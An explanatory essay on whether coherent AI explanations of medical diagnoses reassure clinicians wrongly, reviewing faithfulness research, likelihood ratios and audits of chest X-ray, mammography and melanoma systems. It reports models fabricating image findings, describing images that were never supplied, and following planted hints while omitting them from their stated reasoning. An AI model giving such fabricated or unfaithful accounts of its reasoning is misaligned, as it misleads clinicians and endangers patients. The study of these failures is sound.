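# Do consistent AI explanations reassure clinicians when the reasoning is wrong?

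## What it means for an explanation to fit a diagnosis

Diagnostic AI systems take in a medical image, test results or a written case history and produce a diagnosis, a finding or a proposed treatment, which researchers call the system's advice. Many systems also give reasons for the advice, such as a few lines of clinical prose or a heatmap over the image. Developers add these reasons so that a clinician can check the advice before acting on it. The field that produces them is called explainable AI. Authors in the field often use its central terms interchangeably, so Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) offer the glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* only as provisional definitions.

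In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman has a mild fever and is short of breath two days after abdominal surgery. An AI system processes her chest X-ray and outputs "pneumonia", with the explanation that there is an opacity at the base of the left lung, consistent with pneumonia. An opacity is an area that looks whiter than it should because something other than air fills it. The opacity is real, but the patient has atelectasis, which means that part of her lung has collapsed. Airless lung looks white too. The collapse has also pulled down the fissure, the boundary between two lobes of the lung. A careful reader could see the displaced fissure on the X-ray, but the system's explanation omits it.

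### Four properties of an explanation

Internal consistency means that the stated findings fit the stated diagnosis and do not contradict one another. The example sentence is consistent because pneumonia does cause opacities at the lung base. Factual correctness means that the findings are present in the patient or image and that the medical claims are true, and the sentence is also correct in this sense. Faithfulness means that the explanation names what actually led the system to its output. The opacity may have done so, but we can't tell from the sentence. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, and a tired resident may well find this one convincing. An explanation can have all four properties and still accompany a wrong diagnosis.

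Anyone who knows some medicine can check an explanation's internal consistency from the text alone. Checking its factual correctness requires looking at the film or examining the patient, and checking its plausibility requires asking readers whether they find it convincing. Checking its faithfulness requires experiments on the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

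Small changes to the case show that an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. If the system reported an opacity that was not there, the sentence would be as consistent as before but false. If the opacity were real and the text also mentioned the displaced fissure, every finding would be true but the list would no longer fit the diagnosis, because a fissure pulled towards an opacity suggests collapse. If the system mistook a fold of skin for an opacity, its sentence would be false but still faithful. If it instead responded to a marker that portable X-ray machines leave on films from intensive care, where pneumonia is common, "Pneumonia, because of the portable marker" would be a faithful explanation that no physician would accept, while the sentence about the opacity would be plausible but unfaithful. Shortcuts of this kind do occur. *Vision-language models for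 chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on medical image classifiers that relied on scanner artefacts.

"Faithfulness" and "plausibility" both have competing uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some authors call an output unfaithful when it departs from the user's input or contradicts itself, which has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The survey also describes plausibility as the appearance of coherence and logical consistency. That definition assumes that coherent reasons are convincing. Measuring whether they convince clinicians requires separate terms for coherence and persuasiveness.

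Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is nearly unattainable because an explanation approximates the model's processing and so loses information. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) measures faithfulness by the difference between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and those that actually were. On medical questions, the method revealed explanations that made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer.

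The reasoning behind advice can be wrong in three ways. The cited findings may be true but fit a rival diagnosis just as well. The system may have misread the findings or made them up. Or the diagnosis may be right, but the stated reasons played no part in producing it.

### Why "consistent with" is weak support

To call an opacity consistent with pneumonia is to claim that patients with pneumonia can have one. The phrase is silent about how often patients with atelectasis have one, and the same opacity would have allowed the system to output "consistent with atelectasis" with equal truth. A finding supports one diagnosis over another only through the comparison between them, the likelihood ratio:

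likelihood ratio = P(finding | pneumonia) ÷ P(finding | atelectasis)

Here P(finding | pneumonia) is the probability that a patient with pneumonia shows the finding. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia after seeing the finding are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose that a patient has either pneumonia or atelectasis, but not both, and that the probability of pneumonia was 0.30 before anyone looked at the film. Suppose also that an opacity appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 70% of those with atelectasis. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, so seeing an opacity raises the odds of pneumonia from 0.43 to 0.49 and its probability from 0.30 to about 0.33. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 have pneumonia and 240 of these show an opacity, while 700 have atelectasis and 490 of these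 show one. Pneumonia therefore accounts for 240 of the 730 opacities, or about 33%.

A closer fit between finding and diagnosis would hardly help. If every patient with pneumonia had such an opacity, the probability of pneumonia would still be only 0.38, because seven in ten patients with atelectasis would have one too. Adding similar findings also helps little. Three independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.14, raise the probability to only 0.39, though a paragraph with three supporting findings looks much better argued than a sentence with one.

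A discriminating finding changes the estimate because it is much more likely under one diagnosis than under its rivals. If the displaced fissure has a probability of 0.1 under pneumonia and 0.6 under atelectasis, and is independent of the opacity given the diagnosis, then finding it lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.33 to about 0.08. The system's sentence left out the fissure, the one finding that mattered, and neither checking the sentence for consistency nor checking each of its claims against the film would expose the omission.

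Some real systems have ratios this weak. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from a public collection, using equal numbers of films with and without each finding. MedGemma-4B, the most accurate model overall, answered "yes" for atelectasis on 95% of the films that had it and on about 68% of those that did not. That is a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.4, so a "yes" raises the probability of atelectasis from 50% to 58%. A "no" is much more informative and lowers the probability from 50% to about 14%.

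The phrase "consistent with" adds another difficulty, because radiologists often use it to mean far more than it literally says. Horvat, Moraes and colleagues (2026), in *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, report a lexicon agreed by a 27-member Brazilian panel of radiologists, cancer specialists and a patient representative. It reserves "consistent with" for a probability above 90%, "suggestive of" for about 75% and "possible" for about 50%. MIT IMES's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* describes a different approach, which treats such phrases as ranges of probability, derived from surveys of radiologists, rather than as single numbers. A radiologist who writes "consistent with" under the Brazilian convention is reporting an overall judgement, which may draw on the patient's history and earlier films. A clinician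 who read the AI system's sentence the same way would take pneumonia to be more than 90% likely, when the only evidence in the sentence supports 33%.

### Findings that are not in the image

A made-up finding usually fits the diagnosis. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models three kinds of question about each of 856 chest X-rays and sorted the errors by type. Of the 44,888 errors, 22,560 were fabrications, meaning findings that were not in the reference labels. Self-contradictions made up only 149 of 39,546 errors (less than 0.4%) in the five models for which Wang and Li counted them.

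The exact counts may be somewhat off. Software extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, so a "fabrication" may sometimes be a minor finding that the radiologist saw no need to mention. The errors were also sorted by an AI model from the same family as one of the five. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a ratio of more than a hundred fabrications to each contradiction. A reader who checked these answers for contradictions would have found very few errors.

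Kale and Bajwa found the same pattern with a dangerous diagnosis, pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and the lung collapses away from the chest wall. Two of their models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "no" on all 432 films that showed one, and explained why in specific, calm language. HuatuoGPT-Vision often described the lungs as well expanded, while Qwen described the sign of a pneumothorax and then stated that it was absent. Because the labels in the first collection came from radiology reports, Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on films in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand. Both models again missed all 432, including the 144 largest.

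These models are small, but larger ones do not reliably fix the problem. A version of Qwen ten times larger found 19 of the original 432. MedGemma did improve, from 38% to 57%, when Kale and Bajwa replaced its 4-billion-parameter version with the 27-billion one.

### Right answers whose reasons did no work

An explanation can also cite reasons that played no part in the prediction when the diagnosis is right. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an invented example in which a language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin level. The physician finds these reasons medically sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model based it on the number of days since the last visit or the weekday of the appointment. The prediction may be correct for this patient, but that is no reason to trust the next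 one. A physician who checks the cited values and later learns that the diagnosis was correct will overrate the system.

The clearest evidence that this happens comes from tests that withheld the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images but supplied none. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked for diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than normal results, and its common answers included heart attack and melanoma. On standard test sets, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. The features the models described could not have produced their answers, since there were no images. Yet the team saw no noticeable difference between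 these descriptions and those the models wrote for real images, even when the answer was correct.

Clinicians normally have an X-ray, so it matters how far a system's answer depends on it. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by keeping the question the same and swapping in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label, so that one with the finding replaced one without it, or the reverse. Four of their eight systems clearly used the image, but even these gave the same answer after the swap in roughly 40–52% of the cases they had originally answered correctly, although that answer was now wrong. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" regardless of input. The test covered answers, not written reasons, but it bears on reasons because if a system would also have said "yes, there is an opacity" about a clear X-ray, the opacity did not produce that answer. Some of the unchanged answers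 must be misreadings of the second X-ray, so the share that never depended on the image is probably lower than these figures suggest.

### Forms of explanation

The sentence in the invented case is a textual explanation, which gives reasons for the advice in ordinary clinical language. Researchers call it a self-explanation when a language model writes the reasons for its own output. For example, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, the model in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), writes out its steps, its uncertainty and the competing diagnoses before giving its reading. Radiologists who saw the full text reported more confidence, which the paper presents as a benefit, but greater confidence helps only when the advice is right. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found that clinicians tend to prefer text to heatmaps.

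A saliency map is a heatmap over the image that marks the regions said to have influenced the output, without identifying what was found there. In the invented case, it would highlight the left lung base, where the opacity sits under either diagnosis, so the map could be entirely faithful and still not distinguish pneumonia from atelectasis. Because the map states no findings, internal consistency hardly applies to it. Factual correctness does apply, but only loosely. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate the clinical correctness of both maps and texts on a seven-point scale, separately from whether the advice was right. In one of their cases, the advice was bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, which was wrong, but the explanations shown with it received high ratings.

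Other systems retrieve similar past cases with known diagnoses and display them next to the new one. If they display only films of pneumonia, they make the same omission as "consistent with", because the reader sees how well the new film matches pneumonia but not how well it matches atelectasis. Feature lists, which suit predictions from patient records, rank the inputs that most influenced the prediction, such as age, temperature or white cell count, often with a weight for each. The white cell count in the epilepsy example shows that an entry can look sensible even if it didn't influence the prediction.

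### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. A physician who notices the displaced fissure but still treats the woman for pneumonia after reading the system's sentence has relied on it too much. Agreement does not by itself show overreliance, because physicians are supposed to accept correct advice. A trial can therefore measure overreliance only in cases where the advice is wrong, and one that reports only overall agreement or confidence cannot show whether physicians relied on the system too much.

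Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than other available information. It leads people to act on wrong output and to miss problems the system did not flag. For example, a physician might send home a patient with a pneumothorax after reading the system's report that the lungs are well expanded. Automation bias can cause overreliance even when the system gives no explanation, since a label alone may be enough. To find out what explanations add, an experimenter has to show clinicians the same wrong advice with and without them.

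## How AI justifications are produced, and whether they give the real reasons

A written explanation can expose a wrong diagnosis only if it can include evidence against that diagnosis. The system's design affects how likely this is. Often one component chooses the diagnosis or finding, and another then writes reasons for it. Other systems generate the reasoning first. No design guarantees that the stated reasons are the real ones, so researchers test this by changing the question, the image or the network itself and comparing the output before and after.

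### A classifier picks the label and a decoder explains it

Kayser and colleagues built a system of this kind to produce the chest X-ray explanations in their trial. An image network called DenseNet converts the X-ray into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each holding 1,024 numbers that describe one part of the X-ray. A classifier combines the cells and scores each possible finding. A text decoder then receives the grid and the predicted finding and writes the explanation word by word. The decoder learned from sentences in routine radiology reports that link a finding to the evidence for it.

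In the invented case of the woman with the collapsed lung, the error starts when the classifier scores pneumonia above atelectasis. Such errors are to be expected, because the classifier's weighted AUC was 0.75, which means that a film with a finding scored higher than a film without it roughly three times in four. The decoder, which learned from reports in which a radiologist had already made the diagnosis, then writes a sentence for "pneumonia". Its text can still conflict with that label, because the decoder also receives the image and some of its training sentences express doubt or name other possible diagnoses. But the text doesn't go back to the classifier, so if the decoder mentioned the displaced fissure, the system would still output "pneumonia" with evidence of collapse underneath, and the clinician would have to notice the conflict.

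### A language model justifies a label it receives

A developer can also send an existing classifier's output to a separate language model and ask why this X-ray shows pneumonia. The question presupposes that the label is right, even if the classifier has already made an error. If the language model does not receive the image, it can only guess at the findings from what X-rays with that label usually show. Only the written history could then contradict the label. For example, surgery two days earlier makes a collapsed lung more likely, but a request for reasons in favour of pneumonia does not prompt the model to mention this.

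Such guesses can look like an expert's work. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays without supplying the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, and the team could not tell some of its explanations from the reference ones. That model chose its own answers, so it does not match this design exactly, but it shows that a model can write convincing radiological reasons without an X-ray. In a closer example, from *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 answered a medical image question without the image. It was asked for its reasons only afterwards, and it fabricated a rationale for its answer.

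One safeguard is to have another model check the text against the image, but *Med-StepBench* (2026) suggests that the reasoning in the text can mislead the checker. It tested whether vision-language models, which process images and text together, could tell if statements matched a medical image. The models accepted more false statements as true when the statements came with a written rationale. Rationales written by clinicians misled the models more than those written by language models, which did not consistently lower performance in most of the models tested. A checking model should therefore probably receive only the claim, such as "there is an opacity at the left lung base", without the reasoning that accompanies it.

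### Measurements go into a written report

Some systems measure features of the image and pass the numbers to a language model. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, did this for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Dermatologists often look for asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour in a mole. The system first outlines the lesion and then calculates all three. For asymmetry, it flips the image and compares the two versions:

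asymmetry = Σ |I(x, y) − I_mirror(x, y)| ÷ Σ M(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the value of a pixel, I_mirror(x, y) is the value at the same place in the flipped image, and the sum of M is the number of pixels in the lesion. A perfectly symmetrical lesion scores zero. Border irregularity is the average curvature of the outline, and colour variation is the standard deviation of hue, saturation and brightness. The system sorts the results into five levels of severity. Separately, the model CLIP, which scores how well phrases match an image, selects descriptions such as "ulceration" from a prepared list. The language model DeepSeek then turns the numbers and phrases into a report.

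This design has an advantage over the previous two because its measurements can contradict the label. The system calculates them from the image by fixed formulas, without reference to the label. In Zheng and colleagues' sample report, one measurement contradicts the label. The lesion is labelled suspicious for melanoma, and the report lists severe asymmetry and a highly irregular border, but also a hue variation of only 1.02, described as minimal. The team's list of benign features includes uniform colour. The report addresses this in one sentence: "Low hue variation does not exclude malignancy."

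That sentence is true, but it is as uninformative as "consistent with", since almost no single finding excludes a diagnosis. It leaves out how much less often melanomas have uniform colour than harmless moles do. The language model has reworded evidence against the label as a remark that doesn't count against it. A clinician can still find that evidence in the numbers.

Errors can also enter earlier. A bad outline would distort all three measurements. CLIP may match the wrong phrase to the image, which matters because the high suspicion in the sample report rests on four features. Two of them, ulceration and satellite lesions (small spots next to the main one), came from CLIP's list.

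The measurements also may not explain the diagnosis. The classifier does not receive the asymmetry score when it assesses a new lesion. Zheng and colleagues first trained the system to place each image close to its own measurements in a shared mathematical space, then trained the classifier on the images' positions in that space. Asymmetry may well influence the diagnosis indirectly, but the dermatologists who rated the reports highly for interpretability could not have known whether it did. The team reports no test of whether changing a lesion's asymmetry changes its diagnosis.

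### The model reasons before it answers

Many language models write out their steps before giving an answer, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Of the four designs, this is the only one in which the explanation could prevent the error, because a displaced fissure noted in the second step could change the diagnosis in the last. However, the model can misread the image at the start, and in the outputs that Gu and colleagues checked by hand, later steps often amplified such a mistake instead of correcting it. The steps may also have little influence on the answer, in which case writing them first does not help.

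Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, looked for that influence in 14 language models, using multiple-choice medical questions without images. They first edited the questions, for example by negating a symptom, changing the patient's age or replacing "acute" with "chronic". One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the question was changed to ask about chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning returned to the acute form, and the model again answered acetazolamide. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the team could examine, the reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

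This figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so in most cases the answer did not need to change. A physician who thought the patient's age was irrelevant might not mention it either. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could take account of an edit without restating it. To check their word-matching rule, they had a language model judge meaning instead, and the figure was 74.3%, but that check cannot detect reasoning left out of the written explanation.

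Their other tests do not depend on what the text mentions. The team cut the reasoning short, deleted a step or replaced a decisive word, and then had the model continue from the damaged text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, but the question was still in the prompt, so a model could have solved it again. Asking for an answer without reasoning also made little difference in the median model. Gu and colleagues found something similar with images. On roughly 100 questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini.

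Each of these results has another possible explanation, but together they make it likely that the answers depended little on the written steps. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, because text that did not drive the answer may still correctly describe what did. The evidence is strongest for the 11 small models, which had at most 14 billion parameters. For the three commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the team had stored only the answers. Training a model to reason at length did not clearly solve the problem. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a lower rate of 51%, but mainly because its answers changed more often while its reasoning still did not reflect the edit.

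### Deleting the evidence an explanation cites

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove a cited finding from the case and ask again. If the finding led to the answer, the answer should change. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned this into a score:

score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

Bolla and colleagues' worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what the doctors were most likely to find, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which occurs in DiGeorge syndrome. It cited five concepts: the facial malformations, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands. When the researchers removed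 the jaw and palate from the text, the answer stayed the same. When they removed the heart defect, the model switched to the "double bubble sign", which indicates a blocked bowel on an X-ray. By their count, three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score was 0.60.

Bolla and colleagues applied the test to six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On average, only 23.3% of the cited concepts mattered. Correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). They conclude that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and then rationalise it with plausible clinical language.

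The scores do not establish this, because medical evidence is often redundant. In an invented example, a model weighs two diagnoses, and the right one starts at a probability of 10%. The case contains three independent findings, each ten times as likely under the right diagnosis as under the other. Together they raise the probability to 99%. Deleting any one of them lowers it only to 92%, so the answer doesn't change and the score is zero, even though the model used all three and would return to 10% without them. With only one such finding, the probability would be 53%, and deleting that finding would change the answer and give a perfect score.

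A low score can therefore mean that an answer has strong support. Well-supported answers are more likely to be correct, so correct answers should tend to score lower even if every explanation is faithful. Easy questions should tend to score lower for the same reason, and they did score lower than hard ones. Deleting several concepts together would help to distinguish redundant evidence from rationalisation, and Bolla and colleagues list this as future work.

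A second problem is that language models often choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one alternative otherwise, two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time. If the usual answer appears only 70% of the time, they will disagree 42% of the time. An unstable answer would therefore get a high faithfulness score even if nothing were deleted. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistent a model's answers to a question were, the lower the score tended to be (a correlation of −0.47), and they took this as a warning about consistent answers. Random variation would produce the same pattern if the deletion runs used similar settings to the repeated runs. The researchers describe no control in which they asked the unaltered question again and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway.

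In the newborn example, two of the three concepts that counted as causes were DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands. The case as printed names neither, so the model inferred them, and it is unclear what the researchers removed. The study is also a preprint, and most of the models it tested are small. It does show that an answer often stays the same when a finding cited in its support is removed, but this doesn't establish whether the finding helped to produce the answer.

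Larger commercial models give similar results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason through 100 exam questions and to quote the part of the question behind each step. Blanking out the quoted words changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. The redundancy objection applies here too, and Afolabi and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound on the steps' influence.

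They also report that removing words helped more often than it harmed, and present this as a sign of rationalisation. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because they calculated harm among the questions a model had answered correctly and help among those it had answered wrongly. ChatGPT-5 had answered only about eight of the 100 questions wrongly, so its help rate comes from only those few. Overall accuracy fell slightly in all three models when words were missing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) nevertheless describes this experiment as the closest thing so far to a clinical test of faithfulness, and calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning.

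### Planting a hint

Hint tests avoid the redundancy problem by adding a cause instead of removing one. The researcher asks the model a question, records the answer, then asks again with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biasing cues could steer a model's answers without appearing in its explanations.

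Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Wrong hints reduced ChatGPT-5's accuracy from 92% to 27%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but still followed wrong hints about as often as the other two models.

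This is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than any deletion score. When a model changes its answer because of a hint and then justifies the new answer from the patient's symptoms alone, its explanation leaves out the deciding factor, and a clinician reading it would have no way of knowing. The test does not show how often this happens in practice, since few clinical records contain a line that states the correct answer, and models trained to follow instructions may treat such a line as an instruction. A referral note that mentions suspected pneumonia could plausibly have a similar but milder effect.

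Irrelevant cues do not always change a model's answer. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three example questions whose correct answer was always option B, and then a question with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1–2% of the time. Earlier work had found that such cues did sway language models. The results may differ because newer models are more robust to the cues, or because the exam questions were too easy for the cue to matter.

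### Removing or swapping the image

Like Asadi and colleagues, Gu and colleagues withheld the images from medical questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 87% to 83% on questions from *JAMA*. The team then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still answered 38% of them correctly without it, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored just 3% because it usually declined to answer, which is safer in a clinic.

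A model that scores well without an image may still use the image when it has one. The history and the X-ray may both point to pneumonia, for example, and the model may use either. Swapping the image, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with chest X-rays, tests whether the model uses it. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, so it followed the new image about half the time. The team acknowledges that some of the replacement images may simply have been harder to read.

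These results concern answers, but the findings described in an explanation matter more to a clinician who relies on it. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) examined such descriptions in four models, using Italian medical questions. One question about a heart attack required an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers replaced it with a blank placeholder, several models confidently described tracings that each matched one of the answer options. When the researchers paired the same question with different images, the models sometimes gave the same answer but supported it with contradictory descriptions. The models probably picked the answer from the text and then described an image that would justify it. The study reports these as recurring patterns but does not say how common they were, so it shows that such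 explanations occur, not that most explanations are like this.

Training can make a model's answers depend less on the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested versions of a model on four sets of medical image questions, with the correct images and with the images shuffled among the questions. A version trained with images lost only 10 percentage points on average when the images were shuffled. On one set, a version trained on text alone did better with shuffled images (65%) than with the correct ones (56%). *Beyond Accuracy* interprets this as a sign that relevant images disrupted what the model had learned from text, but the set had 100 questions, so a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

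### Testing a heatmap

Saliency maps need a separate test because they contain no claims to delete. Kayser and colleagues used a common method called Grad-CAM, which takes the grid of numbers that an image network produces and calculates how strongly changes in them would affect the score for a finding, such as pneumonia. It then colours the cells that raise the score. A map from a 7 × 7 grid like theirs has only 49 cells, which software stretches smoothly over the whole film. At that resolution, the warm patch over the woman's left lung base would be too coarse to separate the opacity from the fissure next to it.

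A randomisation test checks whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned, by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. A randomised network cannot recognise pneumonia, so the map should change completely. If it looks much the same, the original map mostly traced edges and shapes in the image, and a clinician could learn little from it about the diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in 2018 and found that some popular methods failed it, while Grad-CAM passed.

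Passing is a minimum requirement, because it shows only that the map depends on the trained network. The map may still highlight the right place for the wrong reason. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that a heatmap cannot express a property of the whole image, such as its brightness. Maps are much better at exposing shortcuts confined to one part of the image. Early studies used them to show that networks were responding to the left and right markers that hospitals put on chest X-rays.

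### Auditing for shortcuts

A shortcut audit looks for features that influence a model across many images, whether or not its explanations mention them. In Janizek and colleagues' method, a vision-language model first scores a set of images against a list of words that includes the 20,000 most common in English. For each word, such as "red", the method then finds the pattern of activity inside the audited model that goes with images matching that word. It calculates how much the audited model's score for "malignant" would change if that pattern became slightly stronger. Repeating the calculation on resampled sets of images shows which effects are unlikely to be due to chance. The result is a ranked list of candidate features, which the auditors test by altering the images.

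Looking inside the model matters because correlations can mislead. Suppose a model correctly relies on lung opacities to detect pneumonia, and an auditor tests it at a hospital where most pneumonia patients happen to have a particular marker on their X-rays. The model's diagnoses will correlate with the marker, so an auditor who relies on correlations will wrongly conclude that the model uses the marker as a shortcut. Janizek and colleagues recreated this situation with artificial images of coloured shapes, for which they could measure each feature's true effect. Their method got the direction of the misleading feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based on correlations.

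The method failed for features that concerned position in the image, which heatmaps handle well. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot apply it to commercial models that they can reach only through an online service. And because it ranks features over a whole set of images, a hospital can use it to learn that a model tends to rely on a marker, but not whether that marker determined a particular patient's diagnosis.

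Exam questions also contain shortcuts, which complicates many of the experiments above. *MedQA-MM* (2026) examined six collections of multiple-choice questions about medical images and rewrote questions to remove cues while keeping the medical content and the correct answer. Removing differences in option length lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, removing conspicuous or absolute wording lowered it by 3.5, and removing words about location lowered it by 4.8. Some correct answers had therefore depended on how the options were written. A model explaining such an answer would presumably have discussed the image rather than these cues.

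### Right answers with wrong reasons

Reviewers can also read each explanation and judge whether it is right. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin and colleagues, 2024), a well-known audit of this type, found that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, often gave flawed rationales for medical image questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so the audit is mainly of historical interest.

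The problem persisted in later models. Gu and colleagues reviewed explanations by hand in a 2025 study that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They again found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. Other explanations described one region after another in orderly steps, but the steps did not lead to the right answer. The team did not count these failures, so its audit cannot show whether they have become rarer since GPT-4V.

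*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) had four models classify mammograms and explain each classification, then compared the category each model gave with the category its explanation implied. One task used BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the answer was wrong, the explanation nearly always matched it. For each model, less than 5% of all cases had a wrong answer but a correct explanation.

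Agreement between an answer and its explanation did not mean that either was correct, however. Both were wrong on 56% of the BI-RADS questions for MedGemma, 83% for Lingshu, 89% for InternVL and 92% for Qwen. No model got both right on more than 34% of these questions, so even for MedGemma, at most about 38% of the answers that agreed with their explanations were correct. On the easier task of judging breast density, both were wrong on 52–67% of questions.

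A coherent explanation can be misleading, as one mammogram shows. The correct category was BI-RADS 0, which means that the patient needs further imaging before anyone can reach a conclusion. InternVL gave that answer, but its explanation described the mammogram as normal, which belongs in category 1. MedGemma also described the mammogram as normal and answered category 1, so its explanation fitted its wrong answer. A clinician who checked only whether each explanation fitted its answer would have rejected InternVL's correct answer and accepted MedGemma's wrong one.

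## How clinicians judge whether a report hangs together

The quickest way to judge an AI report is to ask whether its findings fit its diagnosis, but MedGemma's wrong reading of the mammogram would have passed that test. A clinician who has the image and the patient's history can also compare the report with their own reading, check the diagnosis against the usual criteria and look for findings the report leaves out.

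### What each check can catch

A clinician can check in a few seconds whether a report's findings support its conclusion. This catches reports that contradict themselves, such as one that describes an opacity in the left lung and diagnoses pneumonia in the right. But a report can be wrong throughout and still pass if its errors are consistent with each other. In the invented case, a report would pass if the system described the woman's collapsed lung as infected, diagnosed pneumonia and recommended antibiotics.

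Clinicians who compare the report with their own reading of the image catch invented and misread findings, which far outnumbered contradictions in Wang and Li's tests. But the report also influences where they look. A physician who examines the left lung base because the report mentions it will find the opacity and may never look at the fissure. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with heatmaps. A dermatologist who finds a relevant feature inside the highlighted area will assume, perhaps wrongly, that the system used it.

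Many diagnoses also have established criteria. The ABCD rule for melanoma covers asymmetry, border, colour and differential structure (patterns inside the lesion). Checking a report against such a list catches diagnoses that rest on too little evidence or on something irrelevant, such as the marker from a portable X-ray machine. It doesn't catch invented findings that meet the criteria, and it doesn't help when the patient meets the criteria for two diagnoses. The woman in the example has a fever, breathlessness and an opacity, which are standard signs of pneumonia, so the explanation passes this check too.

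A physician looking for omissions has to start from an alternative diagnosis. She asks what else could whiten the lung base two days after surgery, thinks of atelectasis and checks the fissure. This would expose the error, but nothing in the report prompts her to do it, and she has to know which findings would distinguish the two diagnoses. An omission that affects every report is easier to notice. Zheng and colleagues left differential structure out of their melanoma system because they had no images with expert annotations of it, so all of the system's reports lack one of the four ABCD criteria.

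### Planted errors

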